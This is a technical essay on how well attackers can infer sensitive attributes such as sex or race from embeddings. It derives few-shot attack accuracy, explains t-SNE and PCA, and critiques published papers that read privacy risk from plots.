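The 98.8% figure is for an attacker who knows where the centres are. A real attacker estimates them from auxiliary data, most simply by averaging the embeddings of m labelled people per group, and then assigns each new person to the group with the nearer average. Sorscher and colleagues call this prototype learning. In their experiments, more elaborate classifiers did no better when labelled examples were scarce.

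The accuracy of this attack takes only a few lines to derive. Let Δ be the difference between the true centres and D its length. A new person from group a deviates from the centre of a by a random vector e, and the attacker's two averages miss the true centres by errors ε_a and ε_b. The attacker is right when the person is closer to the average for a than to the one for b. Half the difference between the two squared distances is

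h = ½D² + Δ·e − Δ·ε_b + e·(ε_a − ε_b) + ½(|ε_b|² − |ε_a|²)

and the guess is right when h is positive. On average h equals ½D², since everything else averages to zero. Each coordinate of e has a variance of 1 and each coordinate of the errors has a variance of 1/m, so with N coordinates the other terms have these variances:

- Δ·e, the person's own deviation towards or away from the other group: D²
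- Δ·ε_b, the error in the average for b along the same line: D²/m
- e·(ε_a − ε_b), chance agreement between the person's deviation and the errors in all directions: 2N/m
- ½(|ε_b|² − |ε_a|²), the difference in size between the two errors: N/m²

In many dimensions h is close to bell-shaped, so the accuracy is Φ(SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio is the mean of h divided by its standard deviation:

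SNR = (D²/2) / √(D²(1 + 1/m) + 2N/m + N/m²)

With D² = 20.48, N = 512 and five examples per group, the variances add up to 20.5 + 4.1 + 204.8 + 20.5 = 249.9. The square root is 15.8, the SNR is 10.24/15.8 = 0.65, and the accuracy is 74%. The same calculation for other values of m gives:

| Labelled examples per group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 500 | 98% |
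| Unlimited | 98.8% |

With 10 to 50 examples per category, Song and Raghunathan's attackers would thus get between 82% and 94% accuracy on this embedding. At 50 examples, the chance-agreement term 2N/m has fallen to 20.48, which equals D². Beyond that point, roughly m = 2N/D², most of the remaining error comes from people who really do lie near the other group, and more auxiliary data helps little. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* describes a similar transition for a simplified version of the formula.

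The silhouette is more informative about how many labelled people an attacker needs than about the accuracy of the best attack. When the groups differ in only one coordinate, five examples per group are enough for 98% accuracy. A low silhouette can thus mean that an attacker needs more labelled people, but it doesn't limit the accuracy they can reach with enough of them.

A holder who measures d on a small sample can overestimate the attacker's accuracy. Even if two groups have the same true centre, the averages of n people from each will differ, and the expected squared distance between them is 2N/n if the coordinates have unit variance. With 512 coordinates and 50 people per group, this is 20.48. A holder who split 100 people at random would therefore measure a distance of about 4.5 and predict an accuracy of 98.8% for an attribute that the embedding does not reveal. Subtracting 2N/n from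 the measured squared distance corrects for this.

### The general few-shot formula

In real embeddings the groups differ in size, and they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a formula for this case, which Sorscher and colleagues had derived in 2022. It treats each group as an ellipsoid. In slightly simplified notation, the accuracy on members of group a is Φ(SNR_a), with

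SNR_a = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(m·K_a) + O_b/m + O_a)

Four geometric properties go into it:

- **Signal.** S = D²/R_a² is the squared distance between the centres relative to the total spread of group a.
- **Bias.** R_b²/R_a² − 1 compares the total spreads of the two groups.
- **Dimension.** K_a = (ΣR_i²)²/ΣR_i⁴ counts the directions in which group a varies appreciably, where R_i is the standard deviation along its i-th axis. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and N if the variation is equal in every direction.
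- **Signal-noise overlap.** O_a and O_b measure how much each group varies along the line between the centres. For group a, O_a is D² times the variance along that line, divided by R_a⁴.

For a given total spread, an attacker with few examples does better if the group varies in many directions. A new person's deviation and the errors in the estimated averages are then unlikely to point the same way, so they disturb the score less.

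Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, which had learned 1,000 kinds of object. They chose 1,000 other kinds and, for every pair, assigned each new image to the kind whose average embedding was nearer. Accuracy was 98.6% with five examples of each kind and 92.0% with one. The same procedure on raw pixels or an untrained network was roughly 50% to 65% accurate. They then measured the geometry of each kind from 500 images, and the formula used these measurements to closely predict the errors across pairs.

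Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, also used a version of the formula to predict the errors of four kinds of network on visual puzzles whose rules were missing from their training. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, did the same for picture categories in recordings of human brain activity. All these tests used objects, scenes or puzzle rules. Women and men in a set of face embeddings probably overlap far more than goldfinches and pepperoni pizzas do, and the two groups probably vary in much the same ways.

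The published formula keeps only the dominant terms. One omitted term, the noise-noise overlap, measures how much the two groups vary in the same directions. According to Kishida, leaving it out is safe when the groups vary in few of the available directions, when the centres are far apart, or when there are many examples. The 512-coordinate example meets none of these conditions at m = 5. There S is 20.48/512 = 0.04, K is 512 and both overlaps are 0.04/512. The formula predicts 82% accuracy, while the exact value is 74%. Adding the noise-noise term, which St-Yves and colleagues include, lowers the prediction to 75%. The rest of the gap comes from the N/m² term.

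Sorscher and colleagues and Li and colleagues print R² as the average of the squared radii, while St-Yves and colleagues print it as the sum. If the radii are standard deviations, only the sum is correct. With the average, the formula would predict 98% accuracy for an attacker with five examples per group.

The bias term makes the attack more accurate on one group than on the other. Suppose that in the 512-coordinate example men have a variance of 1.2 on each coordinate and women still have 1. With five examples per group, the attacker's average for men is less precise and tends to lie further from everyone's embedding. For men, this exactly cancels the effect of the distance between the centres, so the attack is right about 50% of the men and 89% of the women. In the ResNet50 experiments, the classifier with one example of each flower recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos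 when choosing between the two. An attacker can correct much of this bias by moving the cut, so a low success rate on the more varied group is poor protection.

Averaging also ignores correlations like the shared lighting in z₁ and z₂. In that example, the average-based attack stays at 69% however many examples the attacker has, while a linear classifier that learns how the coordinates vary together approaches 99.4%. Sorscher and colleagues found that averaging did about as well as a max-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, up to roughly eight examples per class. Beyond that, the max-margin classifier was better. The few-shot formula therefore describes an attacker with few examples, and a holder who worries about an attacker with many should estimate d with the full covariance matrix.

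### Tight clusters by task, loose clusters by attribute

The merged CIFAR-10 classes showed that embeddings can cluster tightly by task and still reveal groups within those clusters, and the silhouette score does little to detect this.

Suppose we add a coordinate to the 512 that holds the task label, with the two task groups 100 apart. Two people with the same task label are then about 32 apart and two with different labels about 105, so the silhouette by task is 0.70. The silhouette by the sensitive attribute, which is independent of the task, is about 0.003. The best attack on the attribute is still 98.8% accurate, because a linear classifier can give the task coordinate a weight of zero. An attacker who averages only a few examples can be misled if the attribute groups happen to contain different mixes of task labels. Comparing people with the same task label avoids this.

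*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) supports this account for real encoders that learn without labels. During training, the spread along the line that separates two classes shrank strongly, while the total spread within each class often stayed large. Most of the variation was therefore in directions that do not affect the distinction. The paper also proves error bounds for classifiers trained on a few examples. The leading term of these bounds depends on the spread along the separating line. In the 512-coordinate example, that spread corresponds to the D² term, which dominates once the attacker has more than about 50 examples per group.

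The paper proves that if two yes-or-no labels are independent and balanced, and the embedding is tight along the separating line of each, then the two lines must be nearly at right angles. In the argument below, u is the direction that separates the task groups, s is the standard deviation within a task group along u, and g is the distance between the centres of the attribute groups. If the attribute's line makes an angle θ with u, people with the same task label but different attributes differ along u by g·cos θ on average. That difference alone produces a standard deviation of at least ½·g·|cos θ| along u, which cannot exceed s, so |cos θ| ≤ 2s/g. With s = 0.5 and g = 4, the cosine is at most 0.25 and the angle is at least 75 degrees.

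Tight task clusters thus push the attribute out of a single direction and leave it free in all the others.

### Groups that are not bell-shaped or equally spread

Φ(d/2) can be too low when the groups differ in spread, as the ball and the shell did. Suppose two groups have the same centre, but one has a variance of 1 on each of 512 coordinates and the other 1.2. Then d is 0, but the average distance from the centre is about √512 ≈ 22.6 in the first group and √614 ≈ 24.8 in the second, with standard deviations of only about 0.7 to 0.8. A classifier that measures distance from the centre gets about 93% right. When a neural network beats a linear probe by a wide margin, as it did on the ArcFace embeddings, the groups may differ in spread or in some similar way that d does not measure.

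The formula's estimate can also be too high, for two reasons. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) found both in 36 vision, language and audio models. They classified each input by comparing it with the average direction of each of 310 to 1,000 classes, depending on the data.

A holder who measures only the distance between two groups and their overall spread could badly misjudge the attacker's accuracy, partly because a group's variation tends to point towards other groups' centres. In DINOv3, an image model, the classifier averaged 85.5% accuracy, but it would have made almost no errors if the variation had been equal in all directions. When Avidan and colleagues rotated each class at random around its own centre, which preserved the distances between centres and the total spread of each class, accuracy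 rose to 100%. Among 89 classes with nearly the same total spread relative to their centre's length, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

The other reason is that real embeddings have heavy tails, so people far from the centre are more common than a bell curve predicts. Even after accounting for the direction of the spread, the Gaussian theory overestimated accuracy in every model. Multiplying the spread by one factor per model, 1.32 for DINOv3 and 1.12 for the language model Qwen3-32B, largely removed the discrepancy. The factor tended to be larger for models with heavier tails, with a correlation of 0.90. The overestimate may be smaller for an attribute with two or three values than for one with hundreds, because an input has fewer wrong classes to land too close to.

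### Which people are most exposed

The 98.8% accuracy is an average, and the risk varies from person to person. In the Gaussian case with equal groups, let p be a person's distance from the midpoint along the best line, in units of spread. The chance that they belong to the group on their side is 1/(1 + e^(−dp)). With d = 4.53, the attacker can be 99% sure about someone at p = 1 and 91% sure at p = 0.5, but can only guess about someone exactly at the midpoint. Only 3.6% of people lie within 0.5 of the midpoint.

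In *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (USENIX Security 2026), Kabir, Sultana and colleagues studied individual risk without assuming any shape. They defined a record's neighbours as the records that differ little from it in the non-sensitive attributes and have the same output label. The share of neighbours with the same sensitive value as the record is its neighbourhood similarity. They count a record as vulnerable if this share is higher than in the dataset as a whole. For instance, a married person is vulnerable if 70% of their neighbours are married but only half of all people in the data are.

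They compared this rule with two actual attacks on models trained on two sets of census records and one of hospital records. The rule correctly predicted whether the attack would succeed on a record in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack and the dataset. They also picked 100 census records at random, altered the data in each one's neighbourhood until it held equal numbers of married and single people, and retrained the model each time. The two attacks then inferred 51 and 49 of the 100 marital statuses correctly, compared with 66% and 70% of records before. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

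The result does not carry over directly to embeddings. Kabir and colleagues studied small neural networks and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, all trained on tables with 10 to 13 columns. The sensitive attribute was one of the model's inputs, and the attacker knew all the other attributes and could query the model. Much of the risk also came from the data, since an attacker who guessed marital status from the other census columns without using the model was right 66% of the time. Almost any attacker who learns from similar cases will do well on people who resemble others with the same attribute, so the high agreement follows partly from how the rule is defined.

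The underlying idea applies to embeddings if the holder chooses the neighbours carefully. In the 512-coordinate example, about 70% of a person's neighbours (the nearest 1% of people by ordinary distance) share that person's attribute. This is above half, so the rule would correctly mark most people as vulnerable, but 70% is far below the near-certainty an attacker can reach. Measuring closeness by the score of a linear probe trained on other people identifies the people at risk much better. Nearly everyone's neighbours would then have the same attribute as them, except for the few people close to the boundary.

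## Drawing a t-SNE plot and reading it for privacy

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE as a variation on an older method that was harder to optimise and tended to crowd the points together in the centre. How the algorithm places the points determines what a reader can learn from the plot.

### Turning distances into neighbours

t-SNE starts from the distances between embeddings. For each person i, it converts the distances to everyone else into probabilities that add up to 1:

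p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−|x_i − x_k|² / 2σ_i²)

Here x_i is the embedding of person i, the sum runs over everyone except i, and σ_i is the width of a bell curve centred on i. Someone close to i gets a high probability and someone far away gets almost none. Suppose there are three other people, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from i. If σ_i is 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. If σ_i is 2, they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, so a larger σ_i gives more of the probability to distant people.

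The perplexity determines the width. It is defined as

perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy, which is larger the more evenly the probability spreads over the other people. If 30 people share all the probability equally, the perplexity is exactly 30, so it works as a rough count of neighbours. In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 for the narrow curve and 2.8 for the wide one. The analyst picks one perplexity for the whole plot, usually between 5 and 50, and the software searches for the σ_i that gives each person that perplexity.

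The resulting σ_i is small where embeddings lie close together and large where they are sparse. This evens out the density, expanding tight groups and shrinking loose ones. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use T-SNE Effectively*, therefore warn that a t-SNE plot does not show the relative sizes of clusters.

Person j may be one of i's nearest neighbours while i is not one of j's, so t-SNE combines the two probabilities:

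p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of people. The p_ij for all pairs add up to 1, and every person has some influence on the layout, including those far from everyone else.

### Arranging the points on the plane

Each person gets a point y_i on the plane, and t-SNE defines the similarity of two points as

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹

The numerator is 1 when two points coincide, and it falls with distance much more slowly than a bell curve does. It has the shape of Student's t-distribution, which is the "t" in t-SNE. The numerator falls to 0.01 when the points are almost 10 units apart, whereas a bell curve of width 1 falls that far at about 3 units.

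This heavy tail makes up for the lack of room on a plane. In 512 dimensions, up to 513 points can be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Trying to preserve every moderate distance on the plot would squeeze most points into the middle. With the heavy tail, people whose embeddings are moderately far apart can be very far apart on the plot, which is one reason t-SNE plots often have wide gaps between clusters.

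The software then looks for positions that make the q_ij resemble the p_ij, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

This is zero when the two sets of numbers are identical. Because p_ij multiplies each term, most of the penalty comes from close neighbours that end up far apart. A pair with p = 0.010 and q = 0.001 adds 0.023 to the total. If the values are swapped, so that distant points end up close together, the pair's own term is −0.002. That mistake is still penalised, because the q_ij must add up to 1 and other pairs then get too little, but the penalty is much smaller. t-SNE therefore preserves neighbourhoods well and long distances poorly.

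To reduce the divergence, the software moves all the points in many small steps. Person j moves person i's point in proportion to

(p_ij − q_ij)(y_j − y_i) / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)

so two points attract each other if they are less similar on the plot than in the embedding, and repel each other if they are more similar.

For the first few hundred steps, the software multiplies every p_ij by a constant, often 12. This phase, called early exaggeration, makes attraction much stronger than repulsion. Neighbours gather into tight clumps, which have room to move past one another. The software then restores the original values and the clumps spread out. Without early exaggeration, a group can stay split in two because another group has settled between the halves.

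The KL divergence has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small movement of the points improves, so the finished plot depends on where the points start. Software usually places them at random near the centre, using a number called the seed to generate the positions. Rotating or mirroring the plot leaves the divergence unchanged, so the axes have no meaning.

### What a PCA plot shows instead

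Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older way to draw high-dimensional data on a plane. It finds the direction v₁ along which the embeddings vary most, and then the direction v₂, at right angles to v₁, along which they vary most among those that remain. Each person's coordinates on the plot are

(v₁ · (x_i − x̄), v₂ · (x_i − x̄))

where x̄ is the mean of all the embeddings. There is no perplexity and no random start. The plot only leaves directions out, so two people are never farther apart on it than in the embedding. If a straight line separates two groups on a PCA plot, a flat boundary separates the same people in the full space.

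PCA can find an attribute that is spread thinly over many coordinates. In the example with 512 coordinates and group centres 0.2 apart on each, the variance is 1 in most directions, but the distance between the groups raises it to 1 + 4.53²/4 = 6.1 along the line between the centres. With a large sample and groups of equal size, that line becomes the first axis, and the plot shows two clouds with centres about 4.5 standard deviations apart.

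However, the attribute disappears from the plot when two other features vary more than it does. Suppose the embedding also records lighting and head position, each in its own coordinate with a variance of 50. These take up both axes and the sexes look completely mixed, although the best attack is still 98.8% accurate. For the same reason, reducing embeddings to about 50 principal components before running t-SNE, as is commonly done, can remove an attribute from the plot that an attacker could still find.

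Unusual points also affect t-SNE and PCA plots differently. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) generated two bell-shaped groups of points in many dimensions, which t-SNE drew as two clusters. When they added a single point at the overall mean, the t-SNE plot no longer showed two distinct clusters. The PCA plot clearly showed where the extra point was.

### What the analyst chooses

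The analyst first chooses a sample, and a small random one may include too few people with a rare attribute. Only 7.4% of the chest X-rays that He, Li and colleagues used show a tube, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 15. At a perplexity of 30, each of those patients has roughly 30 neighbours, but only 14 others have a tube. At least half of the neighbours must therefore come from the other group, even if the embedding separates the two groups perfectly. The analyst can plot more people, lower the perplexity or sample equal numbers from each group, though equal numbers make a rare attribute look common. Several scans of the same patient can also form small clumps of one colour that reflect the patient's identity and not the attribute.

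Perplexity affects how much of the data's large-scale arrangement a t-SNE plot preserves. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson plotted three bell-shaped groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot gave a good sense of these distances, but at lower settings the three groups looked equally far apart. Very low values can also split one group into several. Readers cannot tell from a published plot whether the analyst tried several settings and chose the one with the clearest clusters.

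t-SNE produces a different layout of the same data with each new seed. Clusters usually change places between runs, which is harmless, but a cluster that appears with only one seed in five is probably an artifact of the starting positions. The analyst can run t-SNE several times with the same data and perplexity and keep the layout with the lowest KL divergence.

t-SNE doesn't use labels, so the analyst can colour the same layout first by the task label and then by the sensitive attribute. If the points form clusters by task, colouring by attribute shows whether each cluster contains a mix of attribute values. The plot has little room to show structure inside a tight cluster, so it helps to rerun t-SNE on only the people with one task label, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu did with each merged CIFAR-10 class.

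### Two encoders and 200 faces

*Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (He and Zhang, 2021) made such plots look like an explanation of privacy risk. It compared contrastive encoders, which were then spreading quickly in image recognition, with encoders trained with labels to find out whether the contrastive ones reveal more. The main example used UTKFace, the face collection from Song and Shmatikov's experiment, with gender as the task and race (Black, White, Asian, Indian or Other) as the sensitive attribute.

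They proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the photographs into four equal parts and used one part, fewer than 6,000 images, to train the encoders.
2. They trained a supervised encoder from scratch to predict gender, using ResNet-18, whose embeddings have 512 numbers.
3. They trained a second ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a contrastive method. It first learned from 100,000 unlabelled photographs in another collection, STL10, and then from the faces without their labels. A linear layer on top learned to predict gender.
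4. They trained a small neural network to predict race from the embeddings of the training faces, and tested it on faces that neither encoder had seen.

| | Supervised encoder | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Race accuracy of the attack | 42.2% | 70.1% |
| Race accuracy of always guessing the most common race | 42.1% | 42.1% |

The two encoders were almost equally good at the task, but the attack recovered practically nothing about race from the supervised encoder's embeddings and a great deal from the contrastive encoder's. To understand why, He and Zhang drew t-SNE plots of both encoders' embeddings of 200 random faces, coloured once by gender and once by race. With the supervised encoder, men and women occupied separate regions and the races were mixed together. With the contrastive encoder, men and women were less cleanly separated, with most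 men in the upper part of the plot and most women in the lower part, but the races were easier to tell apart. They concluded that contrastive embeddings carry more information, which helps both the task and the attacker.

The plots are consistent with the attack results, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The supervised plot separates men and women perfectly, but the classifier got one unseen face in eight wrong, so among 200 unseen faces, about 25 should have been on the wrong side or near the boundary. Either the plotted faces came from the training set, which a network fits much better than new images, or t-SNE made the separation look cleaner than it was. The contrastive encoder had also learned from 100,000 additional photographs, so the comparison does not show that the training objective alone caused the difference. Supervised gender classifiers also do not always hide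 race, as Song and Shmatikov's attack had shown.

He and Zhang also varied the attack, and those results help a holder judge the risk better than the plots do. They ran these tests on UTKFace and on three sets of scene photographs. For the scene photographs, the task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and the attribute was the type of scene.

- **Amount of attack data.** They trained the attack on 10% to 90% of its usual data. In most cases, an attack on a contrastive encoder with 10% of the data still did better than an attack on the supervised encoder with all of it. For the faces, 10% is fewer than 600 labelled photographs.
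- **Depth of the attack network.** Going from three layers to as many as six mostly left the accuracy unchanged or lowered it, so a simple attacker already got most of what was available.
- **Size of the embedding.** Among the contrastive encoders, ResNet-18 with 512 numbers leaked more than MobileNetV2 with 1,280 and ResNet-50 with 2,048. He and Zhang conjecture that an attacker finds a larger space harder to decode. The few-shot calculation gives some support, because more coordinates mean more noise for the same distance between groups. But the three encoders also differ in architecture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of design.

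### Other plots read as evidence of risk

Hu and Yang (2020), in *PrivNet*, studied a system that learns about users from the older films they liked and passes their embeddings to a second system that recommends newer films. They added a defence against gender inference and plotted the embeddings of 4,726 users with and without it. Without the defence, women gathered in the top left corner of the plot and men in the bottom right. The two groups were more mixed when the defence was used.

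They then used K-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide the users into two clusters. The V-measure, which is 1 when clusters match the groups exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.0119 without the defence and 0.0027 with it. If the clusters and the genders were each of equal size, 0.0119 would mean that the clusters matched gender for about 56% of users, compared with 50% by chance. The plot suggests a stronger link with gender than the V-measure does because colour helps a viewer notice a gradual shift from one corner to the other, whereas K-means looks for the largest division in the data, which was not gender.

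Neither the visible clusters nor the V-measure shows how large the leak is. In the example where the task groups are 100 apart, K-means would find the task groups and the V-measure for the attribute would be close to 0, yet an attacker could be 98.8% accurate. Hu and Yang trained an attack that identified the gender of 75.6% of users without the defence and 72.5% with it. They do not report how many users were men. Only men had rated 350 of the films and only women had rated 50, so men were probably the larger group, and always guessing "male" would also have scored well above 50%. The defence may therefore have removed most of a leak that was modest to begin with.

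In *Lessons Learned*, Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) used t-SNE for a different kind of inference. Their attacker has a trained network and tries to learn a property of its whole training set, such as the ratio of men to women, rather than anything about an individual. The researchers trained 2,000 small networks for each of three datasets, half on data with one property and half on data with another, and ran t-SNE on the networks' weights.

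| Dataset | Property that differed | Accuracy from the t-SNE plot | Accuracy of a trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | images with or without added noise | 86.7% | 100% |
| UTKFace (faces) | only White people or only others | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Census (income records) | men and women 1:1 or 2:1 | no visible separation | 99.3% |

The plot accuracies come from a simple rule based on distance from the centre of the plot. Stock and colleagues stress that this rule needs no trained attack, although someone still has to know which property belongs near the centre and where to put the threshold. On Census, the plot missed a property that the trained attack almost always detected. Stock and colleagues suggest that the property might have a smaller effect on the weights, or that tabular data might behave differently from images, but they leave the question open. The trained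 attack also had an advantage on all three datasets because it ignored the arbitrary order in which a network stores its neurons. A comparison of raw weight lists treats two networks as different if they store the same neurons in a different order.

Researchers still read privacy risk from such plots, and sometimes take measurements from them. In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (December 2025), Liao, Keung and colleagues attacked networks that predict whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The attack tries to determine whether a given piece of code was in the training set. They drew t-SNE plots of the information available to the attacker and measured the distance between the mean positions of members (code in the training set) and non-members. They report that a larger distance goes with a stronger attack.

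| Network | What the attacker sees | Distance on the plot | AUROC of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | loss | 30.0 | 0.63 |
| BiGRU | loss | 33.0 | 0.47 |
| CodeBERT | loss | 36.6 | 0.73 |
| CodeBERT | embedding, class scores and loss | 67.6 | 0.99 |

The first and last rows fit the claim, but the BiGRU row does not. Its distance was larger than BiLSTM's, yet the attack did slightly worse than chance. Liao and colleagues attribute the weak result to BiGRU's smoother training, which would explain the poor attack but not the larger distance. The unit of distance is also arbitrary, because the scale of a t-SNE plot changes with the number of points, the perplexity and the length of the optimisation. In the first three rows, the attacker has only one number per piece of code, so plotting it in two dimensions adds no information. Two overlapping histograms would have shown the weak signal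 directly.

They also took the wide gap in the last row as a sign that embeddings carry strong traces of membership, but their own attacks do not support this. With the embedding and class scores but no loss, the AUROC for CodeBERT was 0.49. With the class scores, confidence and loss but no embedding, it was 0.995. The attack identified members from the combination of loss and class scores, and the embedding added no usable information.

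*Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) shows the same habit in a milder form. It trains an attack on one social or financial network and uses it to infer several attributes at once, such as age, gender and marital status, for people in another. Song and Palanisamy drew t-SNE plots of the embeddings inside the attack model. The clusters for German, a network of 1,000 bank clients, looked more compact and better separated than the others, and they took this to suggest that the attack works better there. Yet its average AUROC on German was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on Pokec-z, part of a Slovak social network. German came first with two of the three encoders on another measure, the share of people for whom every attribute was right. A reader therefore could not tell from the plot which kind of success to expect.

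### What a coloured plot can suggest

A t-SNE plot coloured by the attribute is most reliable for showing near neighbours, because t-SNE puts the most weight on preserving them. If each person appears once, and each colour occupies its own regions across several seeds and perplexities, people who are close in the embedding probably have the same value of the attribute. An attacker could then guess a person's value from the nearest people whose values are known.

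The holder can check this without a plot by counting neighbours in the original embedding. For the chest X-rays, about 7% of a tube patient's nearest neighbours would have a tube if the embedding were unrelated to tubes. A share of 40% would be a clear warning. This count does not depend on a seed or layout, and the holder can report it with a margin of error.

A plot can also suggest why a leak exists. If the patients with tubes form one region, the holder can colour the same layout by hospital, scanner or year. If the region contains only patients from one intensive care unit, the embedding may mainly reveal where the scan took place, which in turn predicts whether the patient has a tube. The holder then knows which groups to compare when running an attack.

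A mixed plot suggests only that the attribute has little influence on who is close to whom. It does not limit what a trained classifier can extract, as the Census networks showed. A wide gap between groups does not show how large a leak is, since Bergam and colleagues proved that strongly and weakly separated groups can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot.

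## Where a t-SNE plot gives the wrong answer about leakage

A t-SNE plot coloured by a sensitive attribute can mislead in two ways. The colours can look mixed when an attacker can still recover the attribute from the embedding (false comfort), or they can form clear clusters when the embedding reveals little about people outside the plot (false alarm). False comfort is usually more harmful, because it can lead the holder to release embeddings that leak the attribute.

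### Mixed colours over a real leak

Mixed colours on a t-SNE plot don't show that an embedding hides an attribute, though researchers sometimes treat them as evidence that it does. In the earlier example with task groups 100 apart, a plot would most likely separate people only by task, yet an attacker could predict the attribute with 98.8% accuracy. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) compares two encoders trained to judge whether a celebrity's face is attractive, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The standard encoder's t-SNE plot separated the faces by both attractiveness and sex, while the modified encoder's plot separated them only by attractiveness. The paper presents this as a sign that the modified encoder's embedding is more agnostic to sex, but that doesn't follow from the plots.

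Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *On Learning Associations of Faces and Voices*, checked their plots against classifiers. They trained a network to match celebrities' faces to their voices without demographic labels, then plotted 1,000 samples from 250 people it had not seen. Men and women formed clear clusters, but people of the same ethnicity, or with the same answer to whether English was their first language, formed only small clusters scattered across the plot. The table gives the mean average precision of linear classifiers trained on the embeddings, which is higher the better a classifier ranks members of a group above everyone else. Random guessing scores about 50.

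| Attribute | Face embeddings | Voice embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.4 | 90.4 |
| English as first language | 65.4 | 53.9 |
| Black | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 82.5 | 69.6 |
| Hispanic | 74.0 | 58.2 |

The face embeddings contained a good deal of information about ethnicity that the plots did not show. Kim and colleagues themselves warned that missing clusters do not rule out such information. The plot of the voice embeddings was about right for first language, since the classifier predicted it no better than chance.

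These scores may overstate what an attacker could learn about new people. The 250 people included only one American Indian, and the classifier for that group scored 84.5 on faces. Training and testing both require examples of the group, so samples of this one person must have been used for both, and the classifier may have recognised the person. If the researchers split the data for the other groups in the same way, the scores for the Asian group (10 people) and the Black group (19 people) may also partly reflect identity.

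*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* avoids this problem by keeping each patient's images on one side of the split. The researchers drew PCA plots of the embeddings and saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age. But a linear probe on embeddings from MedImageInsight, the encoder in the published plots, reached an AUROC of 0.98 for sex, 0.78 for race and 0.87 for age. The plots combined X-rays with the text of radiology reports, and the large gap between images and text probably took up much of the two axes, leaving little room for other differences to show.

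These were PCA plots, but the same study suggests that t-SNE would also have missed race. It tested a classifier that predicts the most common value among a person's nearest neighbours, and t-SNE is designed mainly to preserve those neighbourhoods. Across six encoders, this classifier's AUROC for race was only 0.53 to 0.62, while a small neural network reached 0.67 to 0.80. For one encoder, CXR-CLIP, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.55 and a linear probe reached 0.82. The average embeddings of the patient groups differed by small amounts spread over many coordinates, much as in the 512-coordinate example.

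Whether an attribute is visible also depends on the projection. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* removed age and income from survey and census tables and tested whether they reappeared in maps of the remaining columns. Its own method, a self-organising map, fits a grid of prototype records to the data. Each person gets the grid position of the nearest prototype and a third coordinate, the distance to that prototype. The table shows rank correlations with the removed attribute, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For t-SNE and PCA, it shows the best correlation along any direction, using the number of output dimensions that worked best. For the self-organising map, it uses only the third coordinate.

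| Data and removed attribute | t-SNE | PCA | Self-organising map |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Canada, age | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| World Values Survey, Romania, age | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| US census, age | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| US census, income | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

An analyst who saw only the t-SNE map would conclude that the Romanian answers had nothing to do with age. The size of the gap still needs confirmation, because the Canadian map had about 194,000 prototypes for 4,018 people and the researchers measured the correlation on the same people they used to fit the map. They also studied only tabular data and attributes with a natural order, so the result does not carry over directly to faces or to an attribute such as ethnicity.

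### The constant that t-SNE ignores

Bergam and colleagues traced several of t-SNE's failures to one property of its first step. The plot does not change if someone adds the same number C to every squared distance between embeddings. With the larger distances, the numerator of p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(|x_i − x_j|² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) does not depend on j, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. The perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so the software also chooses the same σ_i as before.

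In the earlier example, three people at distances 1, 2 and 3 from person i had probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 when σ_i was 1. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The three people are now almost equally far away, but their probabilities are unchanged.

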